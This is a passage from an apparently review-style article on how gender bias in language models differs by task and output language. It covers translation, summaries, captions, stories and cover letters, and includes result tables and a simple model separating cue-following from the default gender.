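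This division is too coarse for comparing biases. Translation and summarisation fall into the same class, but a summary of a news report can leave out a doctor whom a translation would have to mention. Stories about "a doctor" and "a doctor and her patients" are both continuations, but only the second request specifies a gender that the model could get wrong.

Other researchers classify tasks differently. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) separates directed tasks, whose input tightly limits the output, from open-ended ones, and places some tasks, such as goal-oriented dialogue, in between. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021) sorts tasks by what they do to the input's information: a summary condenses it, a transduction such as rewriting preserves it, and dialogue adds to it. That scheme does separate summaries from translations. But none of the three schemes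 sorts tasks by whether the input gives a person's gender or whether the output has to, which are the most important distinctions for gender bias. Four other features matter: whether output words match input words, whether the model can omit or invent people, how long and random the output is, and who the referent is.

### Gender in the input and the output

The first feature is whether the input gives a person's gender. A model can follow a stated gender almost perfectly and still favor one gender when none is stated. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, for short stories about people in 60 jobs. When the prompt gave the main character's gender, the model followed it in 99.9% of stories, but when it didn't, 78.6% of the main characters were women.

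Photographs show a person's gender more or less clearly, unlike a pronoun, which is either present or absent. The person may be in plain view, facing away or wearing a surgical mask. *Women also Snowboard* (2018) therefore trained a captioning model to name the gender confidently when the person's appearance showed it, and to give men and women equal probability when something hid it. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) describes a model that called a woman a man because of a tie. The improved models in that study tended to write "person" when the evidence was vague. The study's gender labels record only outward appearance, since nobody asked the people in the photographs.

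The second feature is whether the output must mark gender. An Italian translation usually must, but an English summary can leave gender unspecified. Even stories can do this, as about half did when Che and colleagues told two other models not to infer gender from the job.

However, models often ignore the neutral option. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) gave four models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, and asked which worker the pronoun meant. The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. On average, they were 6.8 times more likely to choose a job stereotyped as a woman's when the pronoun was feminine.

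### Matching, omitting and inventing people

WinoMT depends on matching words in the translation to words in the source. This is rarely possible with summaries, but a researcher can still match the people mentioned in a summary to those in the source. Steen and Markert (2023) did this mainly by surname in *Bias in News Summarization*.

A story usually has nothing to match, so someone has to identify the main character and then work out that character's gender. Che and colleagues compared two automatic methods with human readers. Rules that counted pronouns labeled 91.0% of stories correctly, and a language model judge labeled 98.5% correctly. In a separate sample of stories on which the two methods disagreed, the rules were right only 23% of the time, mostly because they had counted other characters' pronouns, as can happen in a story about a doctor and a nurse.

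A summary can be biased even if every pronoun is correct, because bias can also affect who gets mentioned. Steen and Markert call it inclusion bias when a person's gender affects how likely the summary is to mention them, and hallucination bias when the people a model invents are more likely to be of one gender. Translations occasionally leave a person out too. Manna and colleagues list omission as one reason their program sometimes found no gender in the Italian.

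### Length and randomness

A longer text does not necessarily involve more choices of gender. In the stories that Che and colleagues studied, which were about 80 words long, the first gendered word settled the main character's gender at least 97% of the time. Such a story therefore counts as one observation when measuring a default, much like one translated noun. But a longer text has more room for unequal treatment, in what the character does, who helps whom and whose skill the narrator praises.

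Randomness affects how many outputs a test needs. Translation systems mostly use some form of beam search, which gives a stable answer, so researchers can read one translation per sentence. They can learn very little about a model's default from a single sampled story. Che and colleagues drew 20 stories for each prompt.

The selection rule can also change the bias itself, though not always by much. Greedy search raised the share of women in Qwen2.5-7B's stories only from 78.6% to 81.7%. An overall share can hide bigger changes within individual jobs, since shifts towards all women in some jobs partly cancel out shifts towards all men in others.

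The rule matters far more in diffusion language models, which start from a blank text and fill in words over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. One such model, LLaDA, gave a woman 66% of the probability in stories about a manager, but its default rule produced a female manager in only 21% of them. The rule fills in the words with the most confident predictions first, and Che and colleagues found that these words tend to create a context that suggests a man before any pronoun appears.

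Less varied text also gets better results on some bias scores. Sheng and colleagues compared methods of choosing words in three older models. Beam search appeared least biased on scores where zero means no bias, but it also produced the least varied text, and none of the scores measured variety. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali social contexts, more randomness in word choice raised the models' agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43 but had no consistent effect on bias in the text they generated.

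### Who is the referent?

Using the wrong pronoun for a doctor in a news report misdescribes a real person. If a model invents a doctor for a story and the prompt doesn't specify the doctor's gender, no pronoun is wrong, and any harm comes from the pattern that readers see over many stories.

When a text refers to the user, English uses "you" regardless of gender, so any bias has to appear in the content rather than in the pronouns. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) studies a related case, in which a request for a story gives the gender of the child who will hear it. By its standard, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the stories when the request says nothing about the child's interests.

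The table shows how the six features typically combine.

| Task | Does the input give gender? | Must the output mark it? | What can a tester match? | Can the model omit or invent people? | Length and randomness | Referent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Italian | Sometimes | Usually | Words | Seldom | Follows the source; low | Third party |
| English summary | Usually | No | People | Yes | Short; low | Third party |
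| English caption | Often, through appearance | No | People in the picture | Yes | One sentence; low | Third party |
| English reference letter | Usually | No, but pronouns are normal | Supplied facts | Mainly invents facts | About a page; moderate | Third party |
| English story | Often not | No, but pronouns are normal | Usually nothing | Invents nearly everyone | Long; high | Invented character |
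| Advice in English | Sometimes | No | Usually nothing | Seldom relevant | Long; high | User |

### The same doctor in five tasks

In one WinoMT sentence, a doctor asks a nurse to help "her" in the operation. An Italian translation might begin "Il dottore ha chiesto all'infermiera di aiutarlo". The doctor is a woman, so "il dottore" and "aiutarlo" ("help him") are errors. The feminine "infermiera" is acceptable because the English doesn't give the nurse's gender.

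Now suppose a newspaper reports the operation and a model summarises the article in English. The summary "A doctor finished his operation with a nurse's help" gets the doctor's gender wrong. "A nurse helped to save a patient" may be accurate, but it leaves out the doctor. To find out whether her gender affected the omission, a researcher would need the same article about a male doctor, and many more pairs like it. A summary could also get her gender right but make a false claim, such as calling her the hospital's first female surgeon when the article doesn't. Steen and Markert found that one summariser invented "firsts" of this kind for women appointed to powerful posts.

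A photograph of the operation has no pronoun to indicate the surgeon's gender. If it clearly shows a woman operating, the caption "a man operates while a woman assists" contradicts the picture. If a cap and mask hide the surgeon's face, "a man" is a guess, unsupported even if true, and "a surgeon" avoids the need to guess.

A model asked for a story about a doctor and a nurse can make the doctor a man and the nurse a woman without making an error. But if it does so in all of a thousand stories, its default is heavily skewed. Changing the request to "a doctor and the nurse who helps her" indicates that the doctor is a woman, so making the doctor a man would then be an error.

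Advice differs most from translation. A user might write, "I'm a doctor, and a nurse keeps questioning my instructions. She did it again today." The message gives the nurse's gender but not the user's. A researcher could add "as a woman" or "as a man" and compare the replies. If the model tells women to soften their tone and men to assert their authority, neither reply is false, so the researcher has to argue that the difference is unjustified.

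These differences affect how researchers measure bias. Sheng and colleagues found that studies of transformation tasks tend to use absolute scores, such as accuracy, while studies of continuation tasks mostly compare results between groups. Accuracy in translating the gender of doctors and a difference in tone between two sets of letters have no common scale, so it means little to call a model "less biased" in letters than in translation. Default gender is one of the few quantities that researchers can measure in much the same way in translation and stories.

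### A model with two parameters

A simple model, made up for this comparison and not taken from any study, separates defaults from the ability to follow cues. Suppose a system follows a gender cue with probability $c$. Otherwise it falls back on its default, which is masculine with probability $m$. Its accuracies on men and women are then

$$A_{\text{men}} = c + (1-c)m, \qquad A_{\text{women}} = c + (1-c)(1-m)$$

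Adding the two equations eliminates $m$, which gives

$$c = A_{\text{men}} + A_{\text{women}} - 1, \qquad m = \frac{1 - A_{\text{women}}}{1 - c}$$

Psychologists use the same algebra to separate deliberate control from automatic bias. In *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, for example, people saw a face and then identified an object as a gun or a tool. The equations separately estimate how well people could tell the objects apart and how much the face influenced their answers.

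Manna and colleagues' results for translation into Italian are enough to estimate both parameters. Their program found no gender in 9.4% of Llama2's translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. If this happened equally often for men and women, Llama2's accuracy among the remaining translations was 80.8 / 90.6 = 89.2% for men and 23.3 / 90.6 = 25.7% for women. That gives $c$ = 0.892 + 0.257 − 1 ≈ 0.15 and $m$ = 0.743 / 0.851 ≈ 0.87. The table shows the results for both models alongside the measured values.

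| | Llama2 | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cue-following, $c$ | 14.9% | 43.2% |
| Measured minimal pair accuracy, readable translations | 14.5% | 42.1% |
| Estimated masculine default, $m$ | 87.3% | 71.1% |
| Measured masculine share without a cue | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| Estimated $m$, jobs stereotyped as men's | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Estimated $m$, jobs stereotyped as women's | 71.5% | 43.1% |

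If each job has a fixed default, minimal pair accuracy should equal $c$, because the sentence that matches the default will have the right gender whether or not the system uses the pronoun, while the other will have it only if the system does. The measured scores are close to this prediction after the same correction for unreadable translations, which assumes that both sentences in a pair are unreadable together. This is limited evidence, because the two numbers will agree for any system that never swaps the genders in a pair. The agreement on $m$ is better evidence, since the measured shares come from sentences with neutral pronouns, which were not used in the estimate.

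The last two rows repeat the calculation for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs, assuming the same share of unreadable translations. Both systems translate nearly all stereotypically male jobs as masculine by default. Almost all of the fall in $m$ from Llama2 to TowerInstruct comes from stereotypically female jobs. TowerInstruct's default is therefore less masculine overall but more stereotyped, the same trade-off that appeared among the translation systems of 2019 and 2020.

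### Where the model is too simple

The estimates of $c$ depend heavily on how one scores the unreadable translations. Counting them all as errors would cut $c$ to 4% for Llama2 and 25% for TowerInstruct.

The model also assumes that a system follows "he" and "she" equally often. This may be false, since Manna and colleagues found that their models generally gave more attention to feminine pronouns than to masculine ones. But dropping the assumption would leave three unknowns, which two accuracies can't determine. How often a system follows the cue can also vary with the language. Models showed less bias in German pronouns than in English ones, probably because German repeats a person's gender in articles and nouns (*GRUFF*, 2026).

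A more serious omission is that WinoMT sentences have only one gendered pronoun each. A news report about several people may have dozens, and a model can copy the wrong one. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024), adding one sentence about another person with a different pronoun reduced accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no mistakes on the same task.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes inside the models. The researchers copied parts of a model's internal state from one text to another and checked which changes switched the pronoun. The pronoun given for that person, the stereotype attached to the job, and the most recent pronoun in the text all influenced the choice. No single influence explained the models' behaviour, but a combination of all three predicted 91% to 99.5% of it. The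 first two overlapped inside the networks, so $c$ and $m$ describe a system's output and probably don't correspond to separate parts of the network.

A system's $m$ also varies by task. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 18 jobs in English, French and Chinese. In English news articles, women's share of main characters was typically more than 60 percentage points higher than men's, while in French stories, men's share was typically more than 40 points higher than women's.

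The wording of a task can change the bias even when the roles stay the same. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* compared eight models' answers to direct questions about 22 roles with the media texts they wrote about those roles. The media texts leaned more towards men than the answers did in 117 of the 176 combinations of model and role. A gender default measured in translation therefore can't be assumed to hold in another task.

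This model of bias does not cover unequal treatment. A system that followed gender cues perfectly and favored neither gender when cues were absent could still write a weaker reference for a woman.

### What happens without a cue

When the input contains no cue, $c$ has no effect and the output depends only on $m$. Suppose further training raised TowerInstruct's $c$ from 43% to 100% and left its $m$ at 71%. The model would no longer use masculine forms for a woman the English calls "she", but it would still use them for about 71% of people whose gender is unstated.

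In English stories, Qwen2.5-7B already follows gender cues almost every time, but most of its characters are still women when the prompt leaves gender open. Better cue-following alone would prevent errors in translations, summaries and letters about people whose gender the input gives, but it would not change which gender a model gives an unspecified "doctor" in a story.

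## Does the output language matter as much as the task?

A system that translates "I am happy" into Italian has to choose between "contento" and "contenta". The masculine default in translation could come from reproducing a source text or from writing in a language that requires this choice. Text written directly in Italian, French or German helps to separate the two causes, because the model still has to choose a gender but has no source text to follow.

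### The same choice without a source text

In a French job application, a man writes "je suis motivé" and a woman writes "je suis motivée". For *You'll be a nurse, my son!*, Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024) had seven language models write more than 52,000 cover letters in French and over 4,100 in Italian, then counted the words that marked gender. The French letters contained twice as many masculine markers as feminine ones, and the Italian letters eight times as many. The models associated feminine forms with jobs involving care, children or physical appearance, and masculine forms with physical, technical and manual work.

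An eight-to-one ratio is about 89% masculine, close to the 86% and 88% that Rescigno and colleagues found in translations into Italian when the English had no gender cue. The studies used different models and counted different things (words in one, people in the other), so the close match may be partly luck. But the letters show that a model can have a strong masculine default in Italian even when it isn't translating.

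French also marks gender on adjectives and many job titles, but grammar alone doesn't determine how strongly a model defaults to one gender, because models differ even when they all write in French. *Bias Leaderboard for Neutral Prompts* ranks models by the gender gap in the French cover letters they wrote when the prompt gave no gender. Among the eight least skewed models in May 2025, the gap ranged from 0.71 for Mistral 7B to 23.7 for Gemma 2 2B. Seven leaned masculine and one leaned feminine.

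In English output, the direction of gender bias seems to differ between translation and direct writing. GPT-4 favoured "he" when it translated from languages without gendered pronouns, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote its stories mostly about women. These are different models, so the difference may not be due to the task.

### When a masculine noun need not mean a man

A cover letter describes its writer, but much text is about people in general. In "Un athlète doit s'entraîner régulièrement" (an athlete has to train regularly), the masculine "un athlète" includes women by convention. This is the generic masculine, a masculine form used for a mixed group or for someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. It looks exactly like the masculine that refers to a man, so the form of the word cannot show which one the writer meant, as *Less than one percent* (2024) points out. A program that counts masculine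 endings will therefore mix the two.

*Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs et al., 2025), a study of German press texts, notes that it is disputed whether the generic masculine is neutral. Experiments with readers mostly suggest that it isn't. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which French and German speakers tended to read masculine plurals as referring to men, even for roles stereotyped as women's. English speakers, who saw nouns without gender, followed the stereotype instead.

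A German experiment, *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, had more mixed results. Participants filled gaps with first names in sentences such as "A hairdresser usually does not work on Mondays. On that day, ___ goes jogging". They were more likely to think of women when the noun was plural or the role was stereotypically female, such as a kindergarten teacher. They were less likely to do so for nouns like "Programmierer" (computer programmer), especially in the singular. The case for using masculine nouns generically therefore has some support for certain nouns, but is weak for the technical jobs where the masculine default matters most.

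Language models don't seem to treat the masculine as neutral either. In *L'écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue*, Ducel, Sato and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small models, in French, to name five famous people in one of 49 roles, such as author or singer. They varied only the form of the role noun, generated 44,100 answers and looked up each person's gender in Wikidata, a public database.

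| Form in the request | Example | Men among the people named, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | auteurs | 80–90% |
| Both, masculine first | auteurs et autrices | 65–72% |
| Both, feminine first | autrices et auteurs | 49–63% |
| Feminine | autrices | 11–36% |

The first row is weak evidence by itself, because in many fields most famous people are men. The fall in the next two rows is stronger evidence, because adding "autrices" should change nothing if "auteurs" meant authors of any gender. However, naming both genders may suggest that the user wants a mixture. A noun with a single form for everyone, such as "artiste", would have been a useful control, but the researchers left such nouns out.

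### Masculine forms in everyday French and German answers

Doyen and Todirascu measured how often the generic masculine appears in answers to ordinary French requests. They removed requests and answers about particular people, so nearly all the remaining masculine nouns should be generic. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, used at least one generic masculine in an average of 27.57% of answers. The figure was 78.55% when the request itself contained a generic masculine.

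The lower figure understates the habit, because many answers mentioned no people. Among answers that did mention people, the share was roughly 69% to 76%. Inclusive forms, such as "il ou elle" ("he or she"), were very rare. Neutral nouns such as "personne" made up 15% to 18% of the nouns for people, but only 5% to 9% when the request contained a generic masculine.

People also use generic masculines. In two collections of human answers, generic masculines made up 61% and 65% of the nouns for people, compared with 54% to 59% in the models' answers. But one of those collections had a smaller share of answers containing any generic masculine than every model did. Whether the models are more biased than people therefore depends on whether one counts nouns or answers, and two collections are too few for a firm comparison.

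Mistral 7B also rarely uses neutral or inclusive forms in German. *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) tested the model on 150 prompts covering 50 situations, each in a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version. Only 12% of the answers used neutral or inclusive forms, although a third of the prompts were neutral. Instructing the model to write neutrally raised this share to 42%.

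None of these masculine nouns misgenders anybody. They resemble "il dottore" for a doctor of unstated gender in a translation, so critics and defenders of masculine generics should each judge the two cases the same way. But when a story follows one particular character and refers to its hero as "le chirurgien" and then "il", the surgeon is a man, and the convention allows no other reading.

### Three languages and three tasks

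Feng and colleagues compared language and task in a single study. They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, on 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. Only nine of the models had French outputs. One task was a forced choice, in which the model completed a phrase such as "Surgeon is ..." with a label from a fixed list, such as "male" or "woman". The other two tasks were writing a story and writing a news article. The study covers 89,253 outputs, about 50 for each combination of model, occupation, language and task.

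For each occupation, they calculated two scores, which they adapted from an earlier study:

$$\text{Stereotype} = P(\text{stereotyped gender}) - P(\text{other gender})$$

$$\text{Balance} = P(\text{female}) - P(\text{male})$$

Suppose a model writes 50 stories about a job stereotyped as a woman's, 40 with a woman as the main character and 10 with a man. The balance and stereotype scores are both 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the job is stereotyped as a man's, the same counts give a balance of 0.6 but a stereotype score of −0.6. The study averages each score over all 18 jobs. Characters of unspecified gender still count towards the total, which pulls both scores towards zero.

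| | Forced choice | Story | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Stereotype 0.5 to 0.8 | Stereotype 0.1 to 0.4 | Stereotype about 0, balance above 0.6 |
| French | Balance positive | Balance below −0.4 | Balance positive |
| Chinese | Stereotype mostly 0.2 to 0.7 | Overlaps with the other tasks | Overlaps with the other tasks |

In English, the stereotype found in the forced choice almost disappears in the news articles, but the articles still aren't balanced. Eight of the jobs are stereotyped as women's and ten as men's, so a stereotype score of 0 and a balance of 0.6 mean that women's share exceeds men's by about 68 percentage points in the first group and 54 in the second. The models wrote mostly about women whatever the job, which leaves little stereotype gap, just as a translation system that always uses the masculine has none.

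In French, the tasks differ mainly in the balance of men and women. When the same group of models wrote about the same jobs, they mostly made the main characters men in stories and women in news articles. French grammar can't explain that reversal, because it applies to both tasks.

The English scores differ clearly between tasks, while the Chinese scores hardly differ. Grammar doesn't explain this, since neither language gives nouns a gender and both have separate written pronouns for "he" and "she". Something else about the languages must matter, perhaps the texts each model learned from, though the study doesn't test this.

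### Why the two effects cannot be ranked

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the task depends on the language. Feng and colleagues measured its size with partial omega squared, which estimates how much of the variation a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain. The interaction's value was 0.495 for balance and 0.278 for stereotype, and they describe it as their largest effect. The value for the choice of model was only 0.106 for balance, and the effect was no longer significant when they used only the nine models tested in all three languages.

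On this evidence, the output language matters as much as the task, but neither has a fixed effect that a tester could correct for. Testers can't reliably predict results for French stories from those for English stories, or results for French news from those for French stories.

The forced-choice task weakens part of the comparison because it differs from a story in answer format as well as purpose. The model has to pick a label in one word, while a story can leave the gender open or let it emerge from a name. The format may therefore explain why the English stereotype score is lower for the story than for the forced choice. However, Feng and colleagues still found a clear interaction between language and genre when they analysed only stories and news articles, which are both free text.

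Another problem, specific to French, is that the prompt has to name the job in some form. If it asks for a story about "un chirurgien", the model may make the surgeon a man because the noun is masculine, as happened with the famous authors. This could account for some of the men in the stories, but if the prompts for news articles used the same nouns, it would not explain why women outnumber men there.

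The AI model that labelled each main character's gender was also less reliable outside English. Its labels matched those of human readers in 91.3% of English texts, 82.6% of French ones and 81.6% of Chinese ones. These error rates are too small to produce a swing from mostly men to mostly women, but they make small differences between languages hard to interpret.

A character's gender is also harder to hide from a classifier in French. Feng and colleagues took 200 texts for each combination of language and genre, deleted names and obvious gender words such as "she", and had a simple classifier guess the character's gender. They scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

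| After deleting names and gender words | Story | News |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.634 | 0.771 |
| French | 0.994 | 0.960 |
| Chinese | 0.674 | 0.646 |

The French classifier could still identify gender from the endings of adjectives and participles. To test whether a model gives women different plots or qualities, a researcher can try to remove the signs of gender from English text and compare what remains. In French, the same deletions leave those endings in place, so a classifier's success is almost no evidence of unequal treatment.

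### How one German noun changes the result

A study of German prompts shows that grammar can influence the gender of the person a model invents, even when the request is meant to be neutral. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) gave eight models six prompts that asked for a description of a fictional person and contained no stereotyped details. They collected about 2,000 outputs per model. The prompts used two words that apply to anyone, "die Person" (the person), which is grammatically feminine, and "der Mensch" (the human being), which is grammatically masculine.

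Four models generated mostly female characters and four generated mostly male ones, so writing in German does not by itself produce a masculine default. But in every model, the character's gender matched the grammatical gender of the noun more than half the time, and in three models it matched close to 80% of the time.

The published figures can be used to estimate how much the noun changed the result. Let $W$ be the overall share of women and $G$ the share of characters whose gender matches the noun's grammatical gender. If the prompts used each noun equally often, the share of women was $W + G - 0.5$ after "die Person" and $W - G + 0.5$ after "der Mensch".

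| Model | Women overall | Match with noun | Estimated women, "die Person" | Estimated women, "der Mensch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% | 94% | 34% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 65% | 43% | 13% |
| Sauerkraut (specialised in German) | 29% | 56% | 35% | 23% |

On these estimates, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 would appear to favour women or men depending on which German word for "person" the tester chose. Claude 3 Haiku invented women almost regardless of the word. An English test avoids this problem because "person" has no grammatical gender, but a German version needs to use both nouns equally often.

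Stereotyping was more consistent than the overall gender balance. In a second set of 457 prompts, which mentioned details such as working on a building site, 58% to 68% of the characters had the stereotyped gender, depending on the model. Texts written for male stereotypes were harder to classify. Gnadt and colleagues suspect that the generic masculine is again the reason, because the masculine nouns in these texts could also be read as neutral.

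Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) compared German and English using the same sentences in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*. They gave models an opening such as "The athletes were waiting on the steps" and measured how likely the next sentence was to mention "men", "women" or "people". In English, the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, usually matched the gender of the first sentence. After a neutral noun like "athletes", "men" was about three times as likely as "women".

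The German model preferred "Männer" (men) whatever form came before it, even a feminine plural such as "Tierärztinnen" (female vets). Inclusive forms such as "Tierärzt*innen" made words for women and neutral words more likely, but not enough to overcome this preference. The difference from the English results could be due to either German grammar or the model, because the study tested only one German model, which was not one of the six English ones.

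### Children's stories in eight languages

The evidence so far mainly concerns which gender a model chooses. Language could also affect unequal treatment when the input already gives the gender. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 349,920 bedtime stories from three small open models. In each prompt, an imaginary parent asked for a story for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. The parent's nationality, religion and social class varied, and native speakers adapted the prompts into eight languages.

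Another model listed the adjectives that described each main character. The researchers compared the lists for boys and girls using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups have the same adjectives in the same proportions and rises the more they differ. They grouped the languages into those with grammatical gender (Spanish, Russian and Arabic) and those without (English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean).

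Llama-3.1-8B's stories for boys and girls differed more in the languages with grammatical gender than in those without it, while Qwen-3-8B's differed about equally in both groups. In every language, both models used more words for warmth and care in girls' stories, so stereotyped descriptions appeared even without grammatical gender.

The Llama result could be an artefact of spelling. In Spanish, a curious boy is "curioso" and a curious girl is "curiosa", and a program that counted these as different adjectives would find a divergence even if the stories described boys and girls the same way. Spelling is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same procedure should also have raised Qwen's scores. With only three languages in one group and four in the other, the cause could also be something other than grammar, such as how much Arabic or Russian text Llama was trained on.

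## How much bias is left when the output must follow a source?

Translation follows its source more closely than any summary does and still shows large biases. This is a reason to doubt the intuition that a model has fewer chances to add its own assumptions when it must follow a source, as in a news summary or a photo caption, than when it makes up a story. Steen and Markert started from this intuition when they tested news summarisers in a study first posted in 2023 and revised in 2024.

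### Measuring bias in a summary

Steen and Markert expect a fair summariser to pass on what an article contains without making its imbalances worse. They don't expect it to correct those imbalances, so a summary of a report on an all-male board should mention men.

To score inclusion bias, they compare men's and women's odds of a mention. Let $p_a$ be the share of people of one gender in the articles whom the summaries mention, and $p_b$ the share for the other gender, with $a$ the gender that does better. Then

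$$\text{Inclusion} = \frac{p_a/(1-p_a)}{p_b/(1-p_b)} - 1$$

If a summariser mentions 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the score is 0.5. A fair summariser scores 0. Odds make it easier to compare a summariser that names many people with one that names few.

For hallucination bias the standard is equal shares, because the article gives no reason for an invented person to be of either gender. With two genders, the score is the distance between the male share of invented people, $q$, and one half:

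$$\text{Hallucination} = |q - 0.5|$$

It runs from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 means that all the invented people have the same gender.

Representation bias covers any other systematic difference between summaries of the same article with men in it and with women in it. The researchers replace names and pronouns with neutral markers, then check whether each summary $s_i$ is more similar on average to summaries of same-gender versions ($u_i$) than to summaries of opposite-gender versions ($\bar{u}_i$). For a set of summaries $S$,

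$$\text{Distinguishability} = \frac{2}{|S|}\sum_i \mathbf{1}(u_i > \bar{u}_i) - 1$$

A score of 0 means the comparison does no better than a coin toss, and 0.24 means it picks the right gender 62% of the time. Steen and Markert treat a high score as a warning sign and then read the summaries, because the score doesn't show that anyone is worse off.

### Why ordinary news articles give misleading scores

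Steen and Markert show that summarising real articles and counting gendered words such as "she", "father" and "women" is not a reliable test of bias, because the articles themselves are unbalanced. Male words make up 62% of the gendered words in CNN/Daily Mail and 74% in XSum, two standard collections of news articles, the second drawn from the BBC. The balance also varies by topic. In CNN/Daily Mail, female words make up 14% of the gendered words in sports articles and 49% in articles about families.

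The paper demonstrates the problem using four simple programs that copy sentences from an article. The scores below, for CNN/Daily Mail, measure how far the male share of gendered words in the summaries is from a standard of either one half or the male share in the articles.

| Program | What it copies | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three sentences | 0.15 | 0.02 |
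| Lead | The first three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | Six random sentences from sports articles, one from family articles, three from others | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sexist | The three sentences with the most male words in sports articles and the most female words in family articles; random otherwise | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If bias is measured against equal shares of women and men, the deliberately sexist program looks almost perfect and the random one looks biased. This is because sports articles mention so few women that the sexist program can hardly remove any, while the women it adds to family summaries bring women's overall share close to half.

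If we compare the summaries with the articles, the random program no longer looks biased, but the topic program still looks worse than the sexist one. The topic program doesn't use gender at all. It gives more space to sport, where most of the people are men. An editor who cares about the overall picture readers get might reasonably object to that too, but the score doesn't show whether a program favors sport or favors men.

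### What the gender-swapped articles showed

To separate the two, Steen and Markert replaced the first names, pronouns and titles of people in 683 newswire articles and kept the news content the same. Linguists had already marked every mention of each person in these articles. Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each article, or 13,660 inputs in all. In one set, half the people in each article were men and half were women. In a second set of the same size, everyone in an article had the same gender, which the test for representation bias requires.

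The models tested were two purpose-built summarisers, BART and Pegasus, and three sizes of the chat model Llama 2. Each summariser was tested in two versions, one trained on CNN/Daily Mail and the other on XSum. All the models are now several generations old.

| Model | Inclusion | Hallucination | Share of named people who were invented | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.02 | 0.39 | 4.7% | 0.21 |
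| BART (XSum) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 51.3% | 0.24 |
| Pegasus (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.03 | 0.38 | 3.3% | 0.15 |
| Pegasus (XSum) | 0.01 | 0.31 | 33.7% | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 3.0% | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 3.0% | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.02 | 0.41 | 1.2% | 0.07 |

Gender barely affected which people the summaries mentioned. The test would have detected a real preference, because adding a request to focus on women raised Llama 2 13B's inclusion score from 0.04 to 0.71. But news articles usually put the most important people first, so when a summariser relies on the opening sentences, there is little room for bias in whom it mentions. Steen and Markert warn that harder selection problems, such as summarising several documents, could produce more bias.

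Most of the people that models invented in their summaries were men, from about 81% for one version of Pegasus to 94% for Llama 2 13B. How much this matters depends on how often a model invents people. About half the people named in summaries by the XSum version of BART were not in the article, compared with about one in eighty for the largest Llama model.

Most of these men came from news in the models' training data, which was mostly about men, rather than from a stereotype. Many were politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin. The models sometimes restored a person's original name when the input gave a different one, or added a first name that the article had left out. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to journalists they had seen in training. The XSum version of BART named the BBC contributor Farai Sevenzo 352 times. When the researchers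 changed surnames as well, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 0.44 to 0.32, but the other models' scores moved by 0.08 or less. In translation, by contrast, a system makes a baker masculine because the target language requires a gender that the source doesn't give.

Distinguishability was highest for the XSum version of BART, the model that falsely described women appointed to powerful posts as the first women to hold them. Its summaries contained 23 mentions of a "first woman" or "first female" and one of a "first man". Ratings by GPT-3.5 found no difference in quality between summaries about men and women, so a general quality check would have missed this pattern.

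### Newer models, in summaries and in translation

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran the same benchmark on eight models from 2024 and 2025, asking for one-sentence summaries of a male and a female version of each article. They also ran WinoMT on the same models in seven languages, which allows a direct comparison between the two tasks. The translation column averages the stereotype gap over the seven languages.

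| Model | Translation: stereotype gap | Summaries: inclusion | Summaries: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15.3 points | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0 points | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.8 points | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 points | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.6 points | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.0 points | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.3 points | 0.026 | 0.379 |
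| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 points | 0.026 | 0.421 |

Inclusion scores are small. The highest, o4-mini's 0.088, corresponds to a difference of at most about two percentage points between men's and women's chances of being mentioned. In translation, the same model was 15 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on counter-stereotypical ones, which was the smallest gap among the eight models.

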